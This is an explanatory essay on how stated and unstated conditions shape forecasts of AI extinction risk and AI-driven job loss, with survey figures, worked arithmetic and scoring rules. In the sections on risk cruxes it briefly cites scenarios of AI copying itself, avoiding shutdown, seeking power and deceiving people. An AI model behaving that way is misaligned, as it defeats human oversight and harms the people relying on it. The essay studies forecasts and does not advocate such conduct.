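*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who came to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. They answered the first of these extinction questions with an added condition, that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event and the 60–80% range afterwards, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023.

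Kestin and Soares say that the added condition may have pushed the answers up. Nobody can tell by how much, because the audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. To measure the effect, they would have had to add the condition for a random half of the audience. Conditions are also easily lost. Their abstract mentions "unimpeded AI development" in one sentence, but the next gives 70% as the audience's estimate of "existential risk from advanced AI" without repeating the condition.

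In a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, asking the same people about the same risks under two conditions. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Experts rated the risks they knew about, out of a list of 24, for the five years to late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a much lower bar than extinction.

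Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures aimed at AI risks, which is close to the frozen-effort default. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address those risks. The average estimate for a catastrophe from misaligned AI was about 17% under the first condition and 9% under the second. The corresponding estimates were 17% and 7% for competition between developers, and 21.5% and 12% for dangerous AI capabilities.

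So the experts thought that a fairly modest response would roughly halve some of the largest risks. Saeri and colleagues described both scenarios briefly because they worried that details such as a percentage of GDP would influence the answers. They acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask how likely either scenario was, so the study has no overall forecast. A reader who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely could put the risk from misalignment at 13%.

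MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, states the business-as-usual result in a headline without its condition. The text below the headline says that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe "under current trajectories". This estimate applies only if people add no further safety measures, as the page explains further down.

### The 2022 tournament and the new expert panel

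In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts took part alongside *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. Because nobody could be rewarded after extinction for having predicted it, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts.

The tournament's extinction question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100. It didn't specify a response and, unlike the AI Impacts question, didn't count disempowerment that left people alive. The median forecast was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

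The Forecasting Research Institute now polls computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They had to imagine a commercial AI system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all desk work and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

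The median expert gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, and gave that condition an 80% chance. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so interpolating gives a date of roughly 2057. This treats the median answers as if they all came from one person. Reporting 2050 as the experts' even-odds date without the condition puts it about seven years too early.

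*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's May and June 2026 forecasts of catastrophes under different speeds of AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. The median was 10% if progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

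Progress might be slow because the technology is difficult or because governments restrict it, and the risk could differ greatly between these cases. The same panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The panel also forecast the risk of catastrophe, but the published results don't include an estimate of how much such a restriction would change it.

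The 2% and the 10% are also hard to combine into an overall forecast. In 2025, panel members predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each of these scenarios as the best match for 2030, which isn't the same as giving each scenario a probability. Someone who is certain that 60% will choose "slow" is certain that "slow" will win the vote, but their answer looks like a 60% chance of slow progress.

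The table collects the main figures. Those from 2022 and 2023 are historical.

| Source | Date | Respondents | Outcome | Stated condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | 29 AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | None | 3% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
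| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Experts on this risk | Catastrophe from misalignment by 2030 | No added safety measures | 17% (mean) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Experts on this risk | Catastrophe from misalignment by 2030 | Cost-effective measures | 9% (mean) |
| Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | 89 people at a talk | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Companies largely unimpeded | 40–60% before, 60–80% after |
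| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Panel experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Panel experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | 10% |

### Sceptics and concerned forecasters

If people disagree about AI risk mainly because they silently assume different responses, discussing those assumptions should bring them closer together. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly, and it published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts, referred by the study's funder and by the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. Participants spent eight weeks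 reading, debating online and talking on video calls.

At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said that something other than the debate had changed their minds.

They also looked for *cruxes*, events observable by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the long-term risk if it happened. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if that happened, and the concerned participants would worry less if it didn't. But when the institute paired sceptics with concerned participants,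 it calculated that learning the answer would narrow the median pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points, or 5%.

This result is about short-term events, so it doesn't settle whether the two groups were assuming different responses later in the century. Simple arithmetic can test that. Suppose that both groups agree on how dangerous AI is with an adequate response and without one, and disagree only about whether the response will come. The concerned group's 20% is an average of the two risks, so the risk without a response must be at least 20%. For the sceptics' overall figure to be 0.12%, they can then give a failed response a probability of at most

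0.0012 / 0.20 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

The sceptics would have to be at least 99.4% sure that society will deal with AI adequately. The institute did find that the two groups had different expectations of society's response, but it also listed disagreements over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone.

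The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Their disagreement about risk by 2100 is therefore partly about when this will happen.

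### Conditional trees

The same institute also tried to find better cruxes by asking 21 experts and three superforecasters, in interviews between 2022 and 2023, what would change their minds (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named events that would raise or lower it. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of such events, with a new probability of extinction on each branch.

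The team turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptics in the earlier study, first spent about a minute on each question. They then spent about twenty minutes on each of the most promising ones, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven concerned experts each answered a few of these questions, chosen at random.

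McCaslin and colleagues rated a question by how much its answer would be expected to change a person's estimate. If the estimate moves from *p* to *q*, the size of the change is

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

They averaged this over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability, and then divided by the value of learning whether extinction happens, which is the largest value any question could have. The result is the share of the person's uncertainty that the question removes.

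The forecaster in the report's first example puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% overall, 5% with a strong response and 30% without one, and gives the response a 40% chance. On this measure, using logarithms to base 2, learning that the response will come has a value of 0.136, and learning that it won't has a value of 0.041. The weighted average is 0.079 out of a maximum of 0.722, so learning the answer would remove about 11% of her uncertainty on average. A low score doesn't mean that an event is unimportant. This response would cut the risk from 30% to 5%, but it scores only 11% because she still wouldn't know whether a catastrophe was coming.

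Questions from the interviews were much more informative than popular AI questions from forecasting sites. Among those that would resolve by 2030, they were nine times as informative on average, judging by the superforecasters' answers. But both sets scored low. The best 2030 question, about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of things such as voting, bank accounts or the internet, removed 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. Most of that came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. This scenario accounted for half of that person's total risk estimate. For the other seven, the average reduction in uncertainty was about 0.5%.

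A popular question about restrictions on computing power scored just 0.13%. The superforecasters may still have thought restrictions useful. Restrictions can offer protection but also be a sign of alarm, and the effects of these on a forecast can cancel out, as with news of a pause. McCaslin and colleagues didn't ask participants to separate what an event would cause from what it would be a sign of. For example, supposing that no safe AGI would exist by 2070 made the concerned experts more worried, but it made the superforecasters less worried on average, probably because they took it to mean that there would be no AGI at all.

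In the superforecasters' highest-scoring question, AI had killed more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it, and a panel of experts then judged that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of it happening again. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance, ten times the 0.6% that the sceptics could have allowed if the only dispute were over responses. These are averages from a very small group, but they suggest that the sceptics were not relying on near-certainty that society would cope.

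Seven of the superforecasters also estimated the risk for combinations of four events, including this one. Their average unconditional estimate was 0.94%, after two of them had sharply raised theirs. The average was 6.2% if AI had killed a million people, the response had failed and extinction-level pathogens were becoming cheap to make, and about 10% if all four events had occurred. The concerned experts' average unconditional estimate was 17%.

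### When a disaster lowers the estimate

A severe warning event could make a concerned forecaster less worried, because it might frighten people into acting. In 2026, for example, some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected warning events to lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

Suppose that an AI system causes a serious accident. The forecaster with the 20% estimate decides that AI is more dangerous than she thought, and raises her risk from 5% to 8% with a strong response and from 30% to 45% without one. If the accident also raises the chance of a strong response from 40% to 90%, her overall risk becomes

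0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.072 + 0.045 = 11.7%.

The accident reduced her estimate by almost half, even though it was bad news about the technology. If the accident had raised the chance of a response to only 50%, her estimate would have risen to 26.5%. Her estimate would have stayed the same if the chance of a response had risen to about 68%.

A forecaster who would lower her estimate of the risk after an accident must raise it if no accident happens. If her overall estimate is 20%, and it would fall to 11.6% after an accident she considers 30% likely, then her estimate without the accident must be 23.6% for the weighted average to be 20%. Each year without an accident should therefore raise her estimate slightly.

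The concerned experts in the conditional-trees study mostly moved the other way. On average, they multiplied their estimate by 1.9 if AI shut many people out of ordinary life, by 1.4 if developers had to disable an AI that was seeking power, and by 1.1 if a leading company's AI turned out to have deceived people at great cost. Only five experts answered each question, and an average can hide individuals who would have become less worried. But as a group, they did not expect the response to a warning to reduce the risk by more than the warning itself raised their estimate of it. Their estimates rose most, by an average factor of 4.2, if heavy investment coincided with too little political attention to safety and agreement among experts that making AI safe is very hard.

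### How much the conditions explain

The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues thought that modest safety measures would roughly halve the risk from misaligned AI. If two people agreed with them, but one assumed those measures would be taken and the other assumed they wouldn't, without saying so, their estimates would differ by a factor of about two, such as 10% and 20%. A stronger response could explain a larger difference, as with the forecaster whose estimates are 5% and 30%. But the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned participants of 2023 differed by a factor of about 170, and assumptions about the response can explain only a small part of that.

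Some of the remaining disagreement might come from ignorance of the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, finds that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. This can't be the whole explanation, because the participants in the 2023 study spent between 25 and 100 hours on the subject and could summarise each other's arguments well, but still disagreed about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous AI. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

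In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues attribute disagreement about loss of control to different expectations about the three conditions they set for it: AI systems' abilities, their tendencies and their deployment. Human responses mainly affect deployment. Two experts who agree that a system could escape and would try to may still disagree about whether it will be deployed in a way that lets it escape.

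## Forecasts of job loss

A worker loses a job to a capable AI system only if an employer decides to use the system instead, and the worker may then find another job. A figure for "jobs at risk" can refer to jobs that AI could do, workers whom employers replace with it, or workers who remain unemployed afterwards. Researchers often estimate how much work AI could do, and readers mistake the estimate for a forecast of how many people will be out of work.

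### From what AI can do to who is out of work

*Exposure* is the share of work that AI can do. *Displacement* occurs when employers cut jobs, or decide not to fill them, because of AI. *Net unemployment* is the share of the workforce still looking for a job after new jobs, changes in demand and government policy have had their effect. Several conditions must hold for exposure to lead to displacement, and several for displacement to lead to net unemployment.

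| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Exposure to displacement | AI does the work reliably and costs less than the worker, counting supervision and mistakes. Laws and customers allow it. The employer chooses to produce the same amount with fewer people. |
| Displacement to net unemployment | Lower prices don't raise demand enough to bring the jobs back. New jobs are too few, come too late, or are ones AI can do as well. People who lose their jobs keep looking for work. Governments don't make up the difference. |

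Suppose AI can do 40% of the work in a country, and employers find it worth using for a quarter of that. AI then displaces 10% of workers. If four in five of them find other jobs, unemployment rises by two percentage points. A newspaper could truthfully report this forecast as 40%, 10% or 2%.

In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI tools could automate the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. According to the NZ Herald, estimates of this kind assume that cost doesn't matter and that employers want to automate as much as possible. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that the bank expects unemployment to rise by only about half a percentage point. This forecast is compatible with the 2023 estimate, which measures how much work AI could automate rather than the expected rise in unemployment.

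### The 47% estimate

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, meaning that they were in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%. With a group of machine-learning experts, they judged 70 occupations, counting one as automatable only if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data. They then trained an algorithm to relate these judgements to nine features of the work, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and used it to estimate a probability for each of 702 occupations, which covered 97% of the workforce.

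The share of jobs counted as being at high risk of automation depends heavily on the probability used as the cutoff. *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018) discusses a later study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which used a cutoff of 70% and put only 14% of jobs at high risk. The study put another 32% of jobs between 50% and 70%, so a cutoff of 50% would have raised the high-risk share to 46%.

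Frey and Osborne's 2013 figure of 47% is an estimate of the share of US jobs exposed to automation. They wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. They left out future wages, the price of equipment, regulation and political resistance, and they didn't try to predict which new jobs would appear.

Others treated it as a forecast. The New Statesman called it "a startling prediction" and noted that President Obama's economic advisers and the Bank of England had adopted the method. Even the Oxford Martin School, where both men worked, later wrote that they had "predicted" that almost half of jobs were at risk. The technology think tank ITIF (2022) declared the forecast a failure because the US economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013. It also found that employment of insurance underwriters, the occupation it lists as most at risk, had grown by 16.4%.

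In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey said that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not estimate the pace of automation. They pointed out that someone making the same estimate in 1900 might have reached a similar number. Farming then employed over 40% of American workers and now employs less than 2%, but most people found other work as those jobs disappeared.

Their defence is right about the number of jobs lost but weaker about timing. In 2013 they wrote that they expected the high-risk jobs could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two". That is a forecast of exposure, so the test is whether machines can do the work of those occupations by about 2033, not what happens to total employment. ITIF's better evidence is that an occupation's risk score correlated only weakly (0.26) with its later change in employment. This suggests that the scores were a poor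 guide to where jobs would disappear first, though it doesn't show that machines couldn't do the work.

Frey and Osborne (2023), in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, describe the 47% more clearly than before, as jobs that "were exposed". They also thought that firms would mostly keep a person involved because AI systems make things up, which is a forecast about the next step, from exposure to displacement.

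### Amodei's warning

Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrases Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as warning in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years. In the nearest direct quotation, Amodei imagines a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". He presumably meant 20% of the workforce, since about 40% of Americans aged 16 or over already have no job, most of them because they are retired, studying or looking after a family.

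The two parts of the warning also describe losses of different sizes. The US workforce is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would put roughly ten million more people out of work. Losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could cause that rise by itself only if there were 20 million such jobs, or about one American job in eight. A rise to 20% would require 54 million of them, a third of all jobs. The top of his range therefore requires heavy losses among experienced or manual workers too.

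According to Axios, Amodei and others expected AI companies to keep improving their systems, the government to neither regulate AI nor warn people, the public to pay little attention, and employers to then replace workers almost all at once. This scenario is close to the frozen-policy default. Amodei gave no probability, and said he was speaking out so that governments and companies would prepare. He compared AI to a train that nobody could stop but that people could still steer. Among other things, he suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, which the government would redistribute. The tax would help people who lost their jobs, but it would save few of the jobs.

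Some reports turned "could" into "will". Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview* opens with Amodei warning that AI "will spike unemployment" and goes back to "could" in the next paragraph. Amodei wasn't consistent either. He told Fox News that AI systems "will" replace entry-level jobs, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*. In a television interview that November, quoted by Quartz, he stated the condition, saying that "without intervention, it's hard to imagine" that there won't be a significant effect on jobs.

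An explicit disclaimer doesn't always stop readers from treating a scenario as a prediction. In February 2026 the investment firm Citrini Research published a story of mass unemployment caused by AI, and wrote in the story's second sentence that it was "a scenario, not a prediction". Share prices fell anyway (Claims Journal, 2026), and a White House economist dismissed the story as "science fiction".

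In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explained why he would "bet pretty strongly" against the labour market adjusting as it had before. Farmers could move to factories because machines had taken over only one kind of work, but AI may be able to do the new jobs as well. It also affects finance, consulting and law at the same time, so a graduate shut out of one can't easily switch to another. Developers fix AI's weaknesses within months, which leaves fewer gaps for people to fill. He expected AI to be capable of most jobs in much less than five years, and gave the longer range because employers would take time to adopt it.

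Dario Amodei sounded more hopeful in May. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports him saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become ten times as productive. He was invoking the *Jevons paradox*, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient.

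Whether this saves jobs depends on demand. If each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases and the price of a case falls to a tenth, all the lawyers keep their jobs only if clients bring ten times as many cases. The elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly demand responds to price. If *e* is constant, cutting the price to a tenth multiplies demand by 10ᵉ. Each case takes a tenth of the labour, so employment changes by a factor of 10ᵉ⁻¹. At an elasticity of 0.5, 68% of the jobs disappear. At 1, employment doesn't change, and at 1.5, it roughly triples. The calculation assumes that AI never learns to do the last 10%, which Amodei's essay gives reasons to doubt. He also admitted in May that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption" before the economy adjusted.

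In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei sees a "decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss "despite all our efforts". His earlier television interview described what happens without intervention, whereas this claim is about the chance of job loss that remains whatever people do. He didn't put a number on that chance. A government that hears only the claim from the interview may expect to prevent job loss, but given the later claim, it should also plan for it.

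Anthropic (2026) published such a plan the same month, with measures for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and a third level at which the link between work and income might break. Anthropic says it can't know which will happen. At around 10%, it would support rules that slow displacement at every firm, since a firm that slows it alone loses business to its rivals. If those rules worked, unemployment might never reach 20%, and nobody would learn whether Amodei had been right about what would happen without them.

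### Economists' objections

One of the strongest objections came from Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, who wrote in July 2026 that AI had not noticeably raised US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, sets out McCrory's reasons. No occupation in the US Labor Department's database consists entirely of tasks that people use Anthropic's Claude for, and complex work still needs someone to direct the system and catch its errors. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among other workers. McCrory didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year either, though he accepted that firms were hiring fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI.

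*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most tasks exposed to AI were of low value or beyond what it could do reliably. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy* reports that Acemoglu has since signed a letter warning that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, possibly with large-scale job losses. His calculation was about AI that firms might realistically adopt in the near term, so it doesn't rule out what the letter describes.

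### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Karger and colleagues, several of them from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked economists for unconditional and conditional forecasts of the US economy. The economists first gave all-things-considered forecasts, then separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and said how likely each scenario was. As in the institute's survey about catastrophes, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario and surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

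The main measure of work was the participation rate, the share of people aged 16 or over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in 2025. Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast* reports that the median economist expected it, all things considered, to fall by 1.6% over five years. The table combines the average probability of each scenario with the median forecasts for 2050 that HCAMag gives.

| AI progress by 2030 | Probability | Participation rate in 2050 |
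|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14% | 55.0% |

Weighting the three forecasts by their probabilities gives a participation rate of about 57.6%, although an average of medians is only a rough guide to what the economists would say overall. They expected participation to fall even if progress is slow, partly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or around ten million jobs, to AI. The economists were much less sure about that scenario. Their forecasts for 2050 ran from 45.5% at the 10th percentile to 61% at the 90th.

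According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the economists expect unemployment of 6% in both 2030 and 2050 if progress is rapid. Amodei's range starts at 10%. The AI in the rapid scenario is about as capable as the AI he expects, so most of this gap must come from different views of how the economy would respond. Karger and colleagues similarly found that their respondents disagreed more about the effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil also separates the question of when AI will do many tasks reliably from the question of how strongly and quickly new jobs will appear.

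Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. Wladawsky-Berger gives a participation rate of 59% for 2030 in the rapid scenario. With 6% unemployment, about 55.5% of adults would then have jobs, compared with 60% now. If everyone who left the workforce had kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would be 11%, which is within Amodei's range. That rate overstates AI's effect, because many of them would have retired anyway. If half of the drop in participation had nothing to do with AI, the rate would be about 9%.

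The three scenarios specify only what AI can do. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use, so each economist's forecast already includes the societal response they expected. Respondents were also asked what particular policies would change, a causal question that surveys about AI catastrophe mostly leave out. The economists thought that retraining would raise labor force participation by one percentage point if progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* converts this to about 2.76 million people, which is only about a quarter of the job loss the economists attribute to AI.

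### What the figures of late 2026 can test

US unemployment fell from 4.2% in June 2026 to 4.0% in November, although HRD America reported that payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs that month. The unemployment and payroll figures come from different surveys. Unemployment can also stay low while jobs disappear, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. Even if none of the 208,000 had found another job, the unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. Goldman also estimated that building data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend.

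Counts of announced layoffs can overstate or understate the number of jobs lost to AI. Executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* calls "AI-washing". The counts also miss jobs that employers never advertise. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it wasn't linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

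These figures show that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but Amodei never claimed that it had. They also count against the idea that unemployment rises soon after jobs become exposed to AI. Amodei says that AI models could barely program four years ago and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies, yet the national unemployment rate has hardly changed.

They are weak evidence about his forecast for 2026 to 2030. Suppose someone gave it a 50% chance of coming true and thought that, if it did, high unemployment was equally likely to arrive at any time between May 2026 and May 2030. An eighth of that period had passed by the end of November 2026, so the lack of high unemployment by then should have lowered the estimate only to about 47%. McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027 and is on course so far. The economists' first forecasts are for 2030, and at most one of their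 three scenarios will happen.

### Losing a job and losing an income

A forecast can predict mass job loss without predicting hardship. In *AI 2040*, the scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. AI and robots produce almost everything, the economy grows enormously, and the government pays every citizen a dividend. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, expects people in this world to have more than they need, though he thinks the social upheaval would be bewildering and perhaps frightening.

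The 8% is a forecast conditional on a deal that holds AI back, because the AI Futures Project presents the deal's effects as predictions. The project expects nearly all jobs to disappear even with the deal. Whether people become poor depends on separate conditions: how much the economy produces, how much of that the government collects, and who receives it. American output is about $90,000 per person a year. If it doubled and the government paid out a fifth, everyone would receive $36,000 a year. If it didn't grow, the same share would pay $18,000.

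The unemployment rate would be of little use in such a world. It could be close to zero if the other 92% were content with their dividend and didn't look for work. Hardship is also possible without mass unemployment, since people's pay can fall while they keep their jobs. Edwards, an economist interviewed by Platformer, points out that the United States already fails to support many people who are out of work. She thinks American workers are more adaptable than forecasts of mass job loss assume, but she still wants the country to overhaul unemployment insurance and healthcare in case those forecasts are right.

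Job loss could make a dividend less likely. Amodei told Axios that democracy relies on the leverage ordinary people have because the economy needs their work, and Kokotajlo worries that governments will care less about citizens they no longer need. Suppose there is a 50% chance of mass job loss and, judging by today's politics, an 80% chance that the government would support everyone affected. The chance of mass hardship appears to be 10%. But if people lose so much influence along with their jobs that the chance of support falls to 50%, the chance of mass hardship is 25%.

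## Checking a forecast whose condition may not hold

If someone forecasts mass unemployment "without intervention" and it doesn't come, they can say that governments intervened, because governments will almost certainly have done something. The condition may honestly reflect what the forecaster believes, but it can also make the forecast impossible to refute. Whether it does depends largely on what the forecaster wrote down beforehand.

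### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually score a probability by its squared difference from the outcome, so lower is better. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this measure, the *Brier score*, in 1950. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, her average score is

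(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if she says *q*. But a single score means little. Even if 70% is exactly right, she has a 30% chance of scoring worse than someone who says 50%.

### Voided questions

Forecasting sites void a conditional question if its condition isn't met. Metaculus, for example, pairs a question about what will happen if a law passes with one about what will happen if it doesn't. Once the outcome of the vote is known, the site annuls the question whose condition wasn't met and scores the other like an ordinary question. Betting sites refund traders when the condition isn't met, as in Hanson's decision markets.

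Leaving a forecast unscored when its condition fails is fair to the forecaster, who shouldn't lose points because a legislature voted the other way, but it also weakens the penalty for exaggeration. Suppose she believes that the risk of some disaster is 20% if nobody responds, and publishes 90% to alarm people. If nobody does respond, the exaggeration raises her expected penalty by 0.7², or 0.49. If she thinks there is only a 5% chance that nobody will respond, the expected increase is about 0.025, no more than if she said 36% instead of 20% on a question that was certain to be scored.

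When a forecast is voided because its condition didn't hold, it can't be compared with what happened. If a government pauses AI development, for example, the forecast of what would happen without a pause is never scored. A good record on both kinds of question would show that a forecaster can predict what happens when governments pause and when they don't, but the pause may not be what causes the difference between those outcomes.

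### A slowdown nobody defined

The forecast by Lifland and colleagues of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose someone puts the chance at 65% on the same assumption. Suppose also that two of the largest AI companies stop training new models for ten weeks in the summer of 2027 while the others carry on, and the year ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher. If ten weeks at two companies isn't a substantial slowdown, the 65% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.65², or about 0.42. If it is, the forecast is void. Both readings are reasonable, and by then everyone involved has a reason to prefer one.

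If the system had arrived that December, the forecaster would have claimed a success despite the pause, and few people would have argued for voiding the forecast. A vague condition therefore lets her count her hits and void her misses. If she made ten such forecasts at 65% and four came true, her average score would be 0.30, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Voiding the six misses would improve it to 0.12.

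She could prevent this by defining a slowdown in advance, for instance as a halt of more than 60 days at any of the four largest companies. Any such cutoff is a little arbitrary, since a halt of 59 days would delay progress about as much as one of 61. A better solution is to give the forecast outcome a separate probability for each length of halt, such as 65% for up to a month, 50% for one to three months and 25% for anything longer, so that one of the three applies whatever happens.

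### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts behave when their forecasts fail. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that when these experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

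Tetlock also asked experts to explain their failures. His chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* covers studies that followed experts as events confirmed or contradicted their conditional forecasts. Experts whose forecasts failed seldom blamed their theory. Some said the conditions of the forecast had not been met, and others said the outcome had almost happened. Those who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union could point to the hardliners' failed coup of August 1991, and those who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could cite the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. Louis Menand's New Yorker review of Tetlock's book lists further excuses, such as being off only on timing or being "wrong for the right reasons".

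Such excuses can be true, and the Quebec vote was close. But experts whose forecasts had succeeded were much less likely to say they had nearly been wrong. A forecaster who claims partial credit for near misses should apply the same standard to forecasts that only narrowly came true.

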